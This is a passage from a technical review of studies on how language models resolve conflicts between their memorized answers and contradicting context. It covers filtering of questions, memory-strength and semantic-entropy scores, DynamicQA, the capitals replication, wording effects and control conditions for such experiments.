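Undoing the averaging gives results close to those for the full set. When a plausible passage contradicted Mistral-7B and the instruction was to follow the passage, the model chose the passage's answer in about 26% of cases, compared with 28.5% for the full set. The printed score was 62.8%. The effect of conflict therefore seems to hold for these items, and it is larger than the printed scores suggest. But the items may not be facts the model has memorized, because a model could pass the check by copying from the supporting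 passage, as in the study by Longpre and colleagues.

Of the six models, GPT-5.2 kept the most questions, but it often failed to give the answers it had endorsed. When told to ignore the passage and answer from its own belief, it gave the endorsed answer 89.2% of the time with a supporting passage, 33.7% with a plausible contradicting one and 71.8% with an implausible one. When told to use only the passage, it was about 31 percentage points less accurate with implausible passages than with supporting ones, the widest such gap among the models.

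In another test, GPT-5.2 received two opposing passages and had to report both answers. It scored 59.7 when the contradicting passage was plausible and 66.6 when it was implausible, on a scale from 0 to 100 that penalizes both missing and extra answers.

One explanation for the drop from 89.2% to 33.7% is that a plausible passage can override a firm memory, even against instructions. Another is that many of the 7,250 answers were never firm, because GPT-5.2 had accepted a candidate that it would not have produced by itself. The 89.2% is weak evidence against this, since the supporting passage contained the answer. Running the same multiple-choice questions with no passage would help to distinguish the two explanations. Comparing plausible with implausible passages also does not isolate the effect of plausibility, because the plausible ones came from the original datasets and GPT-4o made the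 implausible ones by rewriting passages.

### What the filter leaves out

Questions that survive the filter may concern better-known facts. BERT-large was far more consistent on capitals than on ownership, so a strict filter on a mixed set would keep far more questions about capitals. This could change a study's result. When Xie and colleagues showed GPT-4 passages supporting both sides, its memorization ratio was about 80% on the most popular questions, higher than on less popular ones. A difference between filtered and unfiltered questions may therefore reflect popularity as much as stability, unless researchers match the two groups on popularity.

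Filtering also leaves each model with a different set of questions, which makes comparisons between models less reliable. Sun and colleagues could compare OLMo2-7B and GPT-5.2 on the questions kept for both, but there are at most 177 of these, so the margin of error for a rate near 50% would be at least 7 percentage points.

In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) instead used the same set of questions for every model. They sampled 150 multiple-choice questions on health, psychology and economics. A language model classified 142 of them as having a wrong option plausible enough to build a false document around. The researchers kept the 86 questions that each of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, answered correctly at least 80% of the time.

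This makes comparison between models fairer, but a question is dropped if even one model fails it, so adding a sixth model could shrink the set further. The rule also excludes every wrong answer from memory, the only kind that Kortukov and colleagues studied. It tests whether a model answers consistently when a question is repeated, but not when it is reworded. In a related comparison of several datasets, Luo and colleagues asked each question five times in one wording. Four correct answers out of five give a lower bound of only 34% on how often the model answers that wording correctly.

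They also point out that recorded memory answers can go out of date. The PopQA conflict set they took from Xie and colleagues contains the answers GPT-4 gave when the set was built, and a newer model may answer differently. Anyone who reuses such a set has to repeat the closed-book step for each new model.

Finally, a filtered study does not measure how models handle weakly held facts, although a retrieved document is often most useful for these facts. Suppose the text determined 60% of the outputs on the 1.3% of questions that passed the filter for OLMo2-7B. Across the whole starting set, the share could be anywhere from 1% to 99%, depending on the results for the discarded questions. Researchers can narrow that range only by also testing those questions, using a measure that does not depend on a single memory answer.

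## Whether weaker memories give way to context

Researchers who keep the unstable questions can grade each one by how stable the model's closed-book answer is, then check whether a contradicting text changes the less stable answers more often. Most people would expect this, because a model that answers Graz under every wording seems to have a firmer memory than one that varies between Graz, Linz and Salzburg, and so should be less likely to switch to Vienna when a text names it. Several studies support this expectation, but one widely cited dataset suggests the opposite, and the studies measure stability so differently that they may not be testing the same thing.

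### Scoring stability across seven wordings

Li and colleagues turn the groups of matching answers to their seven wordings into a score that they call memory strength. If *n* is the number of wordings and *N*ᵢ is the number of answers in group *i*, then

memory strength = Σ (*N*ᵢ/*n*) ln(*N*ᵢ/*n*).

This is the entropy of the groups with its sign reversed, so 0 is the strongest possible score. If six wordings produce Graz and one produces Linz, the score is (6/7) ln(6/7) + (1/7) ln(1/7), or about −0.41. Seven different answers score −1.95. Li and colleagues then sort the questions into four groups:

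| How the seven answers split | Memory strength | Group |
|---|---|---|
| 7–0 | 0 | High |
| 6–1 | −0.41 | Mid-high |
| 5–2 | −0.60 | Mid-low |
| 4–3 | −0.68 | Mid-low |
| 4–2–1 | −0.96 | Mid-low |
| 3–3–1 | −1.00 | Low |
| Seven different answers | −1.95 | Low |

The high group covers scores from −0.25 to 0, which a question can reach only if all its answers agree. The next group contains only questions whose answers split 6–1. One faulty paraphrase, or one mistake in matching two answers, is therefore enough to move a question out of the high group.

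The score also doesn't reflect which answer is most common. Li and colleagues obtained the memory answers separately, by asking the Natural Questions items closed-book and reusing Xie and colleagues' recorded answers for PopQA. A memory answer may therefore differ from the most common of the seven answers.

### Stronger memories and the order of the options

In Li and colleagues' multiple-choice test with a one-sentence text, all six models chose the memory answer more often, and the context answer less often, when their memory was stronger. This held on both datasets. GPT-4 chose the memory answer in 50% of cases on Natural Questions but only 13% on PopQA, which asks about more obscure subjects and which every model answered less consistently.

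These are the shares of memory answers in percent, for both orders in which the two main options appeared:

| Model | PopQA, memory answer first | PopQA, context answer first | Natural Questions, memory answer first | Natural Questions, context answer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.4 | 59.4 | 7.2 | 22.3 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 1.1 | 5.8 | 3.1 | 19.1 |
| LLaMA3.2-3B | 7.7 | 18.8 | 26.4 | 41.3 |
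| ChatGPT | 3.3 | 6.2 | 19.5 | 34.5 |
| GPT-4 | 13.3 | 21.4 | 50.0 | 49.2 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 4.8 |

In all the main results, the memory answer was listed first. Swapping the options raised LLaMA2-7B's share on PopQA from 0.4% to 59.4%, a larger difference than any between models in the main results. The swap also reversed the comparison between datasets for that model. The trend within each model was more robust, since Li and colleagues found it with the options in either order.

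For some models, the trend is based on very few answers. LLaMA2-7B gave memory answers to 0.44% of 918 PopQA questions, which is only four answers spread over four strength groups. LLaMA2-70B gave about ten on PopQA and Claude 3.5 about six. The evidence is much better for GPT-4, LLaMA3.2-3B and ChatGPT on Natural Questions, with roughly 590, 265 and 210 memory answers.

Memory strength also poorly predicts differences between models or between kinds of question. LLaMA3.2-3B had the weakest memory of the six models but the second-highest share of memory answers. Claude 3.5 often chose "Uncertain" on questions it remembered well, so a strong memory made it less likely to accept the text but no more likely to keep its own answer. ChatGPT's answers were more stable for dates than for people, yet it kept its answer on only 9% of date questions, compared with 25% of questions about people. Within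 the date questions, its share of memory answers rose from 4.8% in the group with the weakest memory to 10.1% in the group with the strongest. These percentages are consistent with 1 of 21 questions and 12 of 119, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

A little repetition was enough to make even GPT-4 answer from memory much less often. On Natural Questions, its share of memory answers fell from 50% to 20% when the same sentence appeared twice, and to 11% when the sentence appeared once with two paraphrases of it.

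### Evidence from confidence and familiarity

Studies that measure strength in other ways have mostly reached the same result as Li and colleagues. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) gave models 1,294 questions with documents in which the answer had been altered by varying amounts, for instance by multiplying a drug dose by ten. For the three models with available token probabilities, they compared the probability of the closed-book answer with how often the model adopted the document's answer. The slopes ranged from −0.1 to −0.45, depending on the subject, so raising the probability of the closed-book answer from 10% to 90% would lower the adoption rate by 8 to 36 percentage points.

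*When to Trust Context* (2025) sorts questions by how well a model knows the answer. As false context became more extreme, the model quickly stopped accepting it for highly known answers, but still agreed with it more than 70% of the time for weakly known and unknown ones.

*Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* compares real entities with invented ones that a model cannot have learned about. For 73 of 122 types of open question, context shifted Pythia-6.9B's answers significantly less when the entities were real.

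The effect does not appear in every model. Fouilhé and colleagues checked whether models keep the correct capital more often for countries that people write about more. They found a clear effect in 17 of 31 models and none in Qwen3-14B or Qwen3-32B. These two models may have trained on enough text to know even the less-discussed capitals well. Or the study's measure of frequency, taken from general web and news text, may not match Qwen3's training data.

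Models may also have to learn to rely on strong memories. In *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 50,000 invented people. Each document described one person twice. If the two descriptions always agreed, the model followed the context when it contradicted the model's memory, even for facts the model recalled with high confidence. The researchers then altered 1% of the details in the first description, so that copying from earlier text was sometimes a mistake, and made some people appear far more often than others. The model then came to prefer its memory for the most frequent people and the context for the rarest, even though it could sometimes recall facts about the rare people correctly.

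In the same study, instruction tuning, which is later training that teaches a model to follow users' requests, reduced memory-following from 87% to 18% for Pythia-6.9B and from 55% to 21% for OLMo-7B. If a model follows nearly every text it is given, the strength of its memories can make little difference.

### DynamicQA and facts that change

In *DYNAMICQA*, Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) reached a different conclusion. To find facts that are likely to have several answers in the training text, they used the editing history of Wikidata, a public database of facts. They called facts with no recorded edits static and those with more than one edit temporal. They also collected disputable facts from controversial Wikipedia articles by looking for words that one editor had changed and another had changed back.

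For each static or temporal fact, the researchers took a passage from Wikipedia and made a second version with a similar but wrong answer. For disputable facts, they used both competing versions. They then tested three models with about 7 billion parameters each. They call a case persuaded if the model gives the context answer after first giving another, and stubborn if it repeats a closed-book answer that differs from the context answer. These are the results for static and temporal facts, in percent:

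| Model | Persuaded, static | Persuaded, temporal | Stubborn, static | Stubborn, temporal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 78.4 | 61.0 | 6.2 | 9.4 |
| Mistral | 70.5 | 51.6 | 5.4 | 7.0 |
| Qwen2 | 61.5 | 44.8 | 6.9 | 7.5 |

The persuasion rate for disputable facts fell between the other two, at 64% for Llama 2. Marjanović and colleagues conclude that facts with conflicting versions in memory are harder to update. Augenstein, one of the team, repeats this in her later overview of the group's work.

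But most of the difference comes from answers that matched neither the context nor the model's own earlier answer. Llama 2 failed to give the context answer in 15% of static cases and 34% of temporal ones, a gap of nearly 19 points. Stubborn cases, where the model kept its earlier answer, account for only about 3 of those points, and the new answers account for the other 15 or so. The model may have drawn these from an unstable memory, or it may have misread the passage. The researchers sampled ten closed-book answers to each question, so they could check whether the new answers were among them.

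### Semantic entropy and the persuasion score

Marjanović and colleagues also measured conflict in memory more directly, with semantic entropy. They sampled ten answers to one wording of the question and grouped the answers that implied each other. If *p*(*g*) is the total probability of the sampled answers in group *g*, and there are *V* groups, then

semantic entropy ≈ −(1/*V*) Σ log *p*(*g*).

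This formula behaves differently from the one that Li and colleagues use. The entropy of ten answers, counted by how often each meaning occurs, cannot exceed ln 10, or about 2.3, but Llama 2's average with this formula was above 17. The formula uses the probabilities of exact strings of words, so a long or unusually phrased answer has a low probability even if the model always expresses the same meaning. Ten samples that all mean Graz but have a total probability of 1% give a score of 4.6, while an even split between the single words "Graz" and "Linz" gives only 0.7.

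Semantic entropy also did not separate the types of fact as the researchers expected. It was slightly higher for temporal than for static facts in Mistral and Qwen2, but slightly lower in Llama 2 (17.4 versus 17.7). *Where Knowledge Collides* cites DynamicQA as evidence that models are more uncertain about disputable facts. This was true of Llama 2 and Mistral, but Qwen2's scores for disputable and static facts were nearly identical.

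To measure the effect of the context, Marjanović and colleagues introduced the coherent persuasion score. They sample answers with and without the context and group each set by meaning. For each group, they average the model's token probabilities, which gives one distribution per group. They then compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between every group from one set and every group from the other. With *R* groups without the context and *U* groups with it, the score is

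*CP* = (1/(*R* × *U*)) Σ Σ KL(*p*ᵣ, *p*ᵤ).

Suppose a model always answers Graz without the text and Vienna with it, and the divergence between those two answers is 6. There is one pair of groups, so the score is 6. If the model instead gives both Graz and Vienna without the text, there are two pairs. One has a divergence of 6 and the other of about 0, so the score is 3. A high score shows that the answers changed a lot, but not necessarily to the answer in the context.

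For Llama 2's answers about temporal facts, this score had almost no correlation with semantic entropy (0.003). Its correlation with the number of edits was −0.27, so the number of edits accounts for about 7% of the variation in the score.

The researchers also predicted whether cases would be persuaded or stubborn, using only those two groups. For Llama 2, an increase of one standard deviation in the number of edits lowered the chance of persuasion by about 8 percentage points, and the same increase in the answer's popularity lowered it by 5. Semantic entropy had no detectable effect for Llama 2, but had small, significant effects in opposite directions for the other two models. All three models were harder to persuade when the answer was more popular, which fits the idea that strong memories resist context.

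### Newer models and earlier commitments

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested five newer models on 450 PopQA questions, split equally into three popularity levels by the subject's monthly Wikipedia page views. In one condition, the model read a sentence stating a false answer, followed by the question. In another, the prompt began with an earlier exchange in which the model gave its closed-book answer. The next message said that a new source disagreed, stated the false answer and repeated the question.

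These are the shares of context-following answers, in percent:

| Model | No earlier answer, least popular | No earlier answer, most popular | After answering, least popular | After answering, most popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 94.6 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7 | 97.3 | 96.0 | 94.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3 | 94.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 |
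| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7 | 72.0 | 84.6 | 53.8 |

When the models had not already given an answer, four of the five followed the false sentence almost every time, so popularity could make little difference. After committing to an answer, all except Gemini followed the false sentence clearly less often for popular subjects. Jeripity Venkata's discussion of the risks gives 94.6% as GPT-5.5's rate for well-known facts, but that is the rate for the least popular third.

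The presence of an earlier answer in the prompt does not seem to fully explain why a model keeps it. When Jeripity Venkata told models in a single message what they had previously said, GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence 98% of the time, compared with 84% in the two-step conversation. Both prompts contained the same earlier answer, although only the two-step conversation warned that a source disagreed.

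*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) tests copying more directly. Models changed their first answer 17% of the time when they could see it and 33% when they could not. When the researchers replaced the visible answer with a wrong one, models abandoned it 75% of the time, but they abandoned their own answer 9% of the time in the same experiment. Copying alone would not produce such a large difference.

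Jeripity Venkata then compared popularity with the number of Wikidata edits. When both were in the same statistical model, popularity predicted resistance and edits did not, which seems to contradict DynamicQA. The estimated effect of edits was +0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.27 to +0.31, so a modest effect in either direction remains possible.

### Edits, wording and missing knowledge

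Jeripity Venkata suggests that the two studies disagree because DynamicQA contains facts that change, such as who is prime minister, while PopQA mostly contains stable ones. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Marjanović and colleagues built DynamicQA's static and temporal sets from PopQA.

A more likely explanation is that the two studies counted different edits. Marjanović and colleagues counted changes to one fact, such as the producer of a film, and found at most 23. Jeripity Venkata counted every change to the subject's whole entry and found about 70 on average. Adding a film's running time, for example, increases the second count but doesn't change the fact in the question. Jeripity Venkata acknowledges that this may have weakened the measure.

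Neither count measures how stable a model's recall is. An editor may correct a typing error or a wrong identifier that never affected the model's training text, and web pages can contradict each other about a fact that nobody has edited in Wikidata. Jeripity Venkata did not ask the questions in several wordings, so the study is evidence about familiarity but not directly about stability.

Li and colleagues and Marjanović and colleagues both measured variation in the answers, but only Li and colleagues reworded the questions. Marjanović and colleagues sampled answers to a single wording repeatedly, which can miss instability that rewording reveals. This could help explain why semantic entropy did not predict persuasion in their study. The single wording is not a sufficient explanation, though, because Wu, Wu and Zou also used one wording and found that the answer's probability did predict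 context-following. Semantic entropy is also sensitive to phrasing and length, which may matter as much.

Another difficulty is that unstable answers may come from guessing or from competing knowledge. If a model names Graz four times and Linz three times, its memory strength is −0.68 whether it is guessing or has learned both claims. There is no reason to expect a text to have the same effect in both cases, because only a model that has learned the claims has knowledge that could compete with the text.

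Most of the evidence that weak memories give way to context involves missing knowledge. The clearest case is invented entities, and rarely mentioned people or places are similar. DynamicQA was meant to capture competing knowledge, but without context the models it tested correctly answered only 9% to 13% of the static questions and 7% to 10% of the temporal ones. The finding that static facts are easy to update is therefore largely about facts the models could not recall. The low accuracy could also hide an effect of stability, because there were few strong memories to compare with the weak ones.

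However, correctness is an imperfect guide to memory strength. *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (2026) classifies a model's answers to 400 items with and without the supporting text. Without the text, the model gave a consistent correct answer to 54 items and a consistent wrong answer to 41. Both groups were defined to include only items the model answered correctly with the full text, so they do not show how often the text corrects consistent errors. In Jeripity Venkata's single-message test, Llama followed the false sentence for 83% of the questions it had first answered wrongly and 57% of those it had answered correctly. The other four models showed no significant difference.

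Kim, Kim and colleagues' method could help distinguish missing knowledge from competing knowledge. Researchers could train a model on some facts that appear only once or twice and others that appear many times in two contradictory versions. They could then select facts from each group with equally unstable closed-book answers and compare how often the model follows a text that gives a third answer.

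The test format also matters. Li and colleagues list the memory answer among the options, and Jeripity Venkata's two-step conversation repeats it. DynamicQA does neither, so the model has to recall its earlier answer after reading the passage. Showing the model the memory answer may make a strong memory look more influential in the first two studies.

But familiarity also has an effect when the prompt does not show the memory answer. In another of Jeripity Venkata's tests, the prompt contained only the false sentence, the question and an instruction to answer from the model's own knowledge. DeepSeek followed the false sentence for 76% of the least popular subjects and 39% of the most popular. Llama did so for 56% and 27%. Each group had only 33 or 34 questions, but the differences are large.

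### How much could the labelling error explain?

Memory strength can seem to affect how often a model follows the text even when it doesn't, because a fresh answer from an unstable memory often differs from the recorded one. If a text determines half of the outputs for every question, and the seven closed-book answers match the model's true answer frequencies, the expected share of outputs labelled memory-following is 50% for a unanimous question, 38% for a 6–1 split, 30% for a 5–2 split and 7% for seven different answers. This resembles the trend that Li and colleagues report, even though the text has the same effect in every group.

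The study's multiple-choice format does not rule this out. If the model's fresh answer is missing from the list and it chooses "Uncertain", the share of memory answers still falls as stability falls. If it chooses the context answer instead, the share of context answers also rises, from 50% when the model's answers to a question are unanimous to 93% when it gives seven different answers. That would reproduce both trends in the study. The false trend disappears only if the model chooses the memory answer whenever its fresh answer is missing.

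The error is probably too small to explain the whole difference between GPT-4's results on the two datasets. Suppose the text had the same effect on both, and GPT-4's answers to Natural Questions were perfectly stable. For the error alone to reduce the share of memory answers from 50% to 13%, two of GPT-4's answers to a PopQA question would have to agree as rarely as 27% of the time, or 44% with the options in the other order. GPT-4's recall on PopQA is probably more stable than that, since its answers were among the most stable of the models tested. But the error could account for a good part of the gap, and differences in popularity and subject could account for more of it.

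A cleaner test is to let the model write freely and measure how often its answers follow the context. Fresh answers from an unstable memory then count as "neither" and leave the context-following share unchanged, provided that the model would not have given the context answer anyway. Li and colleagues' exclusion rule helps to meet this condition. Wu, Wu and Zou used free answers, and a model would be unlikely to give many of their altered answers, such as tenfold doses and absurd names, by itself. The labelling error therefore cannot explain most of the effect they found. Their milder changes are weaker evidence, because a slightly different number or name may be one of the model's own guesses.

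Jeripity Venkata's main analysis excludes answers that match neither the memorized answer nor the context, so the error can recur. But in a second analysis that counts these answers as failures to follow the context, popularity still has a significant effect for every model except Gemini.

The error cannot have produced DynamicQA's result either. If temporal facts are less stable in memory, models should sometimes give the context answer by chance and so look easier to persuade on those facts, but Marjanović and colleagues found them harder to persuade. However, in some of the many temporal cases where the model gave a new answer, it may have been answering from memory, and the error could have hidden this.

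There is better evidence that models follow a text more readily when they know little about the subject or assign their own answer a low probability. It is still unclear whether they also do so when they have learned two competing answers.

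## Controls when the context is present

A model might give the same answer without the added text. To tell whether the text caused the answer, researchers need to know what the model answers when the prompt has the same form but the added text makes no claim about the question. Yu and colleagues' capitals experiment, which Fouilhé and colleagues repeated and extended in September 2026, shows how much the form of a prompt can affect the answer.

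### The capitals experiment and its replication

In the original experiment, Yu and colleagues paired 248 countries with false capitals and had Pythia and GPT-2 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters answer in a full sentence. They labelled each sentence by whether it contained the false capital or the true one.

Pythia's training text is public, so researchers could count how often each name occurs in it. Models gave the memorized capital more often for countries that the training text mentions often, and larger models gave it more often overall. Models were less likely to repeat the name in the false statement when it was common, such as Beijing, than when it was rare, such as Palikir.

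Fouilhé and colleagues ran the experiment on 31 models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families, the largest with 32 billion parameters. They dropped pairs in which the supposedly false capital was also correct, which left 47,299 prompts about 218 countries. They also added five other kinds of fact. Most of the original findings held. Across all models and kinds of fact, the rank correlation between model size and memory-following was 0.53. Pythia-12B gave the memorized capital in 11% of prompts about the least-mentioned tenth of countries and in 75% of prompts about the most-mentioned tenth.

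Other results depended on the model family. Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, lowered memory-following by 13 percentage points on average in Qwen3 but raised it by 21 in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3. For questions about book authors, the two 8-billion-parameter models moved about 60 points in opposite directions. The researchers kept the inputs identical by giving every model plain text without its usual chat format, but they also limited output to ten tokens, which left the reasoning models no room to reason.

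### How far the wording moves the result

To test the effect of wording, Fouilhé and colleagues changed only the text after the false statement. They used the original question-and-answer format and four unfinished sentences: "The capital of Poland is", "Poland's capital is", "I learned that the capital of Poland is" and "Of course, the capital of Poland is".

Qwen3-14B gave the memorized capital 0% of the time in the question-and-answer format, 71% after the plain unfinished sentence and 95% after the one beginning "Of course". The gap between the wordings with the highest and lowest rates was 7 to 16 percentage points in GPT-2 models, but 90 in Pythia-12B, 92 in Qwen3-Base-8B and 82 in a Ministral-3 reasoning model.

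The paper's abstract gives the largest effect of phrasing as 80 points, but its results and conclusion give 95. The 80 probably comes from an earlier test of Pythia models alone, in which context-following varied by at least 80 points, according to an appendix. The 95 comes from extending the test to all 31 models.

When the prompt contains a false statement, some of these wordings may hint at which source to use, much as an instruction would. "Of course" suggests common knowledge, and "I learned that" suggests something the speaker has just read. Without the false statement, both still prompt the model for Poland's capital. Jeripity Venkata found that telling models to answer from their own knowledge instead of the document lowered context-following from nearly 100% to between 6% and 71%. But such a hint cannot easily explain the 71-point gap in Qwen3-14B between the question and the plain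 unfinished sentence.

The choice of wording may also explain why a country's frequency made no difference to Qwen3-14B. Fouilhé and colleagues tested frequency in the question-and-answer format, where the model gave the memorized capital in only about 1% of prompts, so the rates for common and rare countries could hardly differ. The plain unfinished sentence, where the rate was 71%, would be a better test. This explanation is less convincing for Qwen3-32B, whose rate was about 12% for both rare and common countries.

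### Filler, position and negation

Models follow a fluent passage more often than a single sentence. When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the false statement with a passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on it, context-following rose in all 31 models, by a median of 19 points and by as much as 57. The passage is both longer and more detailed than the sentence, and the plant-cell filler, at about 128 tokens, helps to separate the effects of length and detail.

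In most model families, the passage's content seems to matter more than its length. If length were responsible, the filler should have had the same effect as the passage, but outside the Pythia family it often lowered context-following.

The filler's effect also depended on its position and on the wording. Pythia-2.8B's rise from 29% to 93%, described earlier, came with the filler between the false statement and the question. When the filler came first, the rate was only 41%. After "Poland's capital is", Pythia models rarely gave the false answer without filler but often gave it with 128 tokens of filler. A control measured with one wording may therefore be wrong for another.

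In another test, the researchers changed the statement to "The capital of Poland is not London" and checked whether the model gave London or Warsaw the higher probability. These are the shares of prompts in which Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-12B preferred the city named in the statement:

| Model and filler | "is London" | "is not London" |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B, no filler | 29% | 9% |
| Pythia-2.8B, plant-cell filler | 93% | 64% |
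| Pythia-12B, no filler | 51% | 9% |
| Pythia-12B, plant-cell filler | 62% | 26% |

For Pythia-2.8B, the filler raised the share by 64 points when the statement affirmed that London was the capital and by 55 points when the statement denied this. Most of the filler's effect therefore did not depend on what the statement claimed. The model may have repeated a name it had just seen or failed to account for the word "not". A study that used only the affirmative statement would label all of these answers context-following.

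### What the models could recall without the false statement

Fouilhé and colleagues measured each model's recall without a false statement, and this baseline affects how some high context-following rates can be interpreted. Pythia-160M followed the false statement in 71% of prompts across the six kinds of fact, but it could recall only 13% of the facts. All of its context-following answers could have been about the 87% it did not know, so the rate is not evidence of how the model resolves a conflict.

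Pythia-12B followed the false statement in 81% of prompts and could recall 53% of the facts. Even if it followed the statement on all of the 47% it could not recall, at least 34 percentage points must come from facts it could recall. The statement therefore overrode what the model could recall for at least 64% of those facts.

Models with at least 1.4 billion parameters could recall 85% or more of the capitals and official languages, so contexts that contradicted these facts created real conflicts with what the models had memorized. The GPT-2 and smaller Pythia models recalled none of the book authors. The researchers also report that even small models gave the correct answer a higher probability than a random alternative at least 50% of the time. But a model choosing at random would also score 50%, so the lowest of these scores are not evidence of stored knowledge.

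The baseline used the plain unfinished sentence, while the main capitals experiment used the question-and-answer format. Wording had large effects when the false statement was present, so researchers should measure recall with the same wordings they use to test the conflict.

### Four conditions over the same wordings

A fuller design asks each question in four conditions:

- no text
- irrelevant text of the same length as the conflicting text
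- supporting text, which states the model's most common closed-book answer
- conflicting text, which states a different answer

Every condition uses the same wordings, instruction and decoding settings, and puts the text in the same position. The supporting and conflicting texts should also state their answers equally often, because adding a second copy of the false statement was enough to raise context-following to between 85% and 97% in Pythia models.

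Researchers have used original, altered, empty and random passages for years, though often for training. *DisentQA* (Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022) used all four to train models to give one answer from the passage and another from memory. One example shows why a control is still needed when a model labels an answer as coming from memory. Asked about a man on a reality television show, the model gave Scott Disick as its answer from memory when it saw the original passage. When the passage named a different man, the answer it labeled as memory changed to Kanye West.

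Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, compared prompts with no added text to prompts with conflicting, supporting or irrelevant text. To find clear examples of conflict, they selected questions that a model answered correctly in all five wordings without the text, but answered with the text's alternative when the conflicting text was added. This selection suits a study of what changes inside the model, but not a study of how often models follow a text, because it keeps only the questions where the model followed it.

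Suppose researchers use 20 new wordings to ask where the invented composer Ilse Varn was born. The supporting text names Graz and the conflicting text names Linz.

| Condition | Linz | Graz | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| No text | 4 | 13 | 3 |
| Irrelevant text | 5 | 11 | 4 |
| Supporting text | 1 | 19 | 0 |
| Conflicting text | 15 | 3 | 2 |

The model names Linz in 15 of 20 outputs with the conflicting text and in 5 of 20 with irrelevant text. The content of the conflicting text therefore accounts for 50 percentage points of the 75% that an ordinary study would report as context-following. Comparing the conflicting text with no text would give 55 points, which includes any effect of having extra text in the prompt. Here that effect is a single output and could be chance.

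The text raised the share of Linz answers by 50 points, but it may have determined a larger share of the outputs, because some of the answers it determined might have been Linz anyway. If the text is equally likely to determine the output whatever the model would otherwise have said, it determined about two-thirds of all outputs, because it changed 10 of the 15 answers that would not have been Linz to Linz. This share is the quantity *L* from the earlier calculation with four possible answers. Unlike the 50-point increase, *L* can be estimated only with that extra assumption.

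The supporting text shows whether the model can use a passage in this format. Here it raised the number of Graz answers from 11 to 19. If the count had stayed at 11, the model might be ignoring every passage, and a low rate of context-following would not indicate a strong memory. The supporting text also shows how much agreement with a passage can inflate apparent recall, since the model would probably have answered Graz only about 11 times without it.

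Researchers have to generate new outputs for the no-text and irrelevant-text controls. If they keep a question because the model did not answer "Linz" when first asked, the first run contains no Linz answers by construction. Reusing that run as the baseline would bring back the error the control is meant to remove.

### Choosing the irrelevant text

Models can respond differently to a blank passage than to an irrelevant one. Neeman and colleagues trained some of their models to reply "unanswerable" when the passage was empty or random. Of these, the models trained without altered passages gave that reply every time the passage was empty, but only 28% to 36% of the time when it was random.

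Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, divide irrelevant text into "easy" text, which is about another topic, and "hard" text, which is about the same topic but does not answer the question. They found that hard text interfered more with the models' answers. For Varn, a passage on plant cells would be easy, and one on her operas would be hard.

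The hard version is a better main control because it also accounts for the effect of reading about Varn. It must not name or hint at any of the candidate cities. An easy passage is useful as a second control. If the two controls give different results, the topic of the text is affecting the answer even without a claim about her birthplace.

Neither version controls for the appearance of the word "Linz". A third passage could mention the city without linking it to Varn's birth, for example by saying that another composer once performed there. If the model then names Linz in 9 of 20 outputs, up from 5 with ordinary irrelevant text, the mention alone accounts for 4 of the 10 extra Linz answers, and only the other 6 depend on the claim.

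Matching length matters most for long documents, but two studies disagree on how to do it. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that 30,000 extra tokens lowered the performance of Llama and Mistral models by at least 7.9%, even when researchers hid those tokens from the models' attention. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) argues that hiding tokens itself harms performance, because it leaves gaps between positions that do not occur in training. In a retrieval test with 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, accuracy was 96% to 99% with the filler visible and 48% to 54% with it hidden.

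Blank space is also a poor filler. In the same paper, 4,096 tokens of it lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 59.1% to 36.0%, while the same amount of neutral prose lowered it only to 57.5%. Ordinary readable prose is therefore the safest filler. Most conflict passages are far shorter than 4,096 tokens, so the filler's topic will usually matter more than its exact length.

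### Comparing whole answer distributions

Counting Linz answers ignores changes among the other answers, and under greedy decoding it also misses changes in probability that are too small to alter the output. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, by Kevin Du and colleagues, offers two scores that use the whole distribution. The persuasion score measures how much one context *c* changes the answers to a question *q*:

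*ψ*(*c*, *q*) = Σₐ *p*(*a* | *c*, *q*) log [*p*(*a* | *c*, *q*) / *p*(*a* | *q*)].

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answers with that context and a reference distribution, *p*(*a* | *q*). A score of zero means that the two are identical. The susceptibility score averages persuasion over many contexts, weighted by how likely each one is:

*χ*(*q*) = Σ꜀ *p*(*c*) *ψ*(*c*, *q*).

Persuasion is a property of a text, and susceptibility of a question. A question is highly susceptible if the model's answers to it depend heavily on which context precedes it. Susceptibility is defined as the mutual information between context and answer.

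The reference distribution needs care. It is natural to read *p*(*a* | *q*) as the model's answers with no text. But for susceptibility to equal mutual information, it has to be the average of the answers over all the contexts in the study. The choice makes a large difference for Varn. These are the persuasion scores of the three texts, using natural logarithms and treating the 20 outputs as probabilities:

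| Text | Compared with no text | Compared with the average over the three texts |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Supporting | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Conflicting | 0.73 | 0.38 |

The conflicting text is by far the most persuasive when the baseline is no text, but the supporting text scores slightly higher when the baseline is the average. The susceptibility score, 0.28, is the mean of the last column and would change if the study included more texts naming Linz or fewer naming Graz. The paper acknowledges that the scores depend on the sampled contexts, which may not represent every application.

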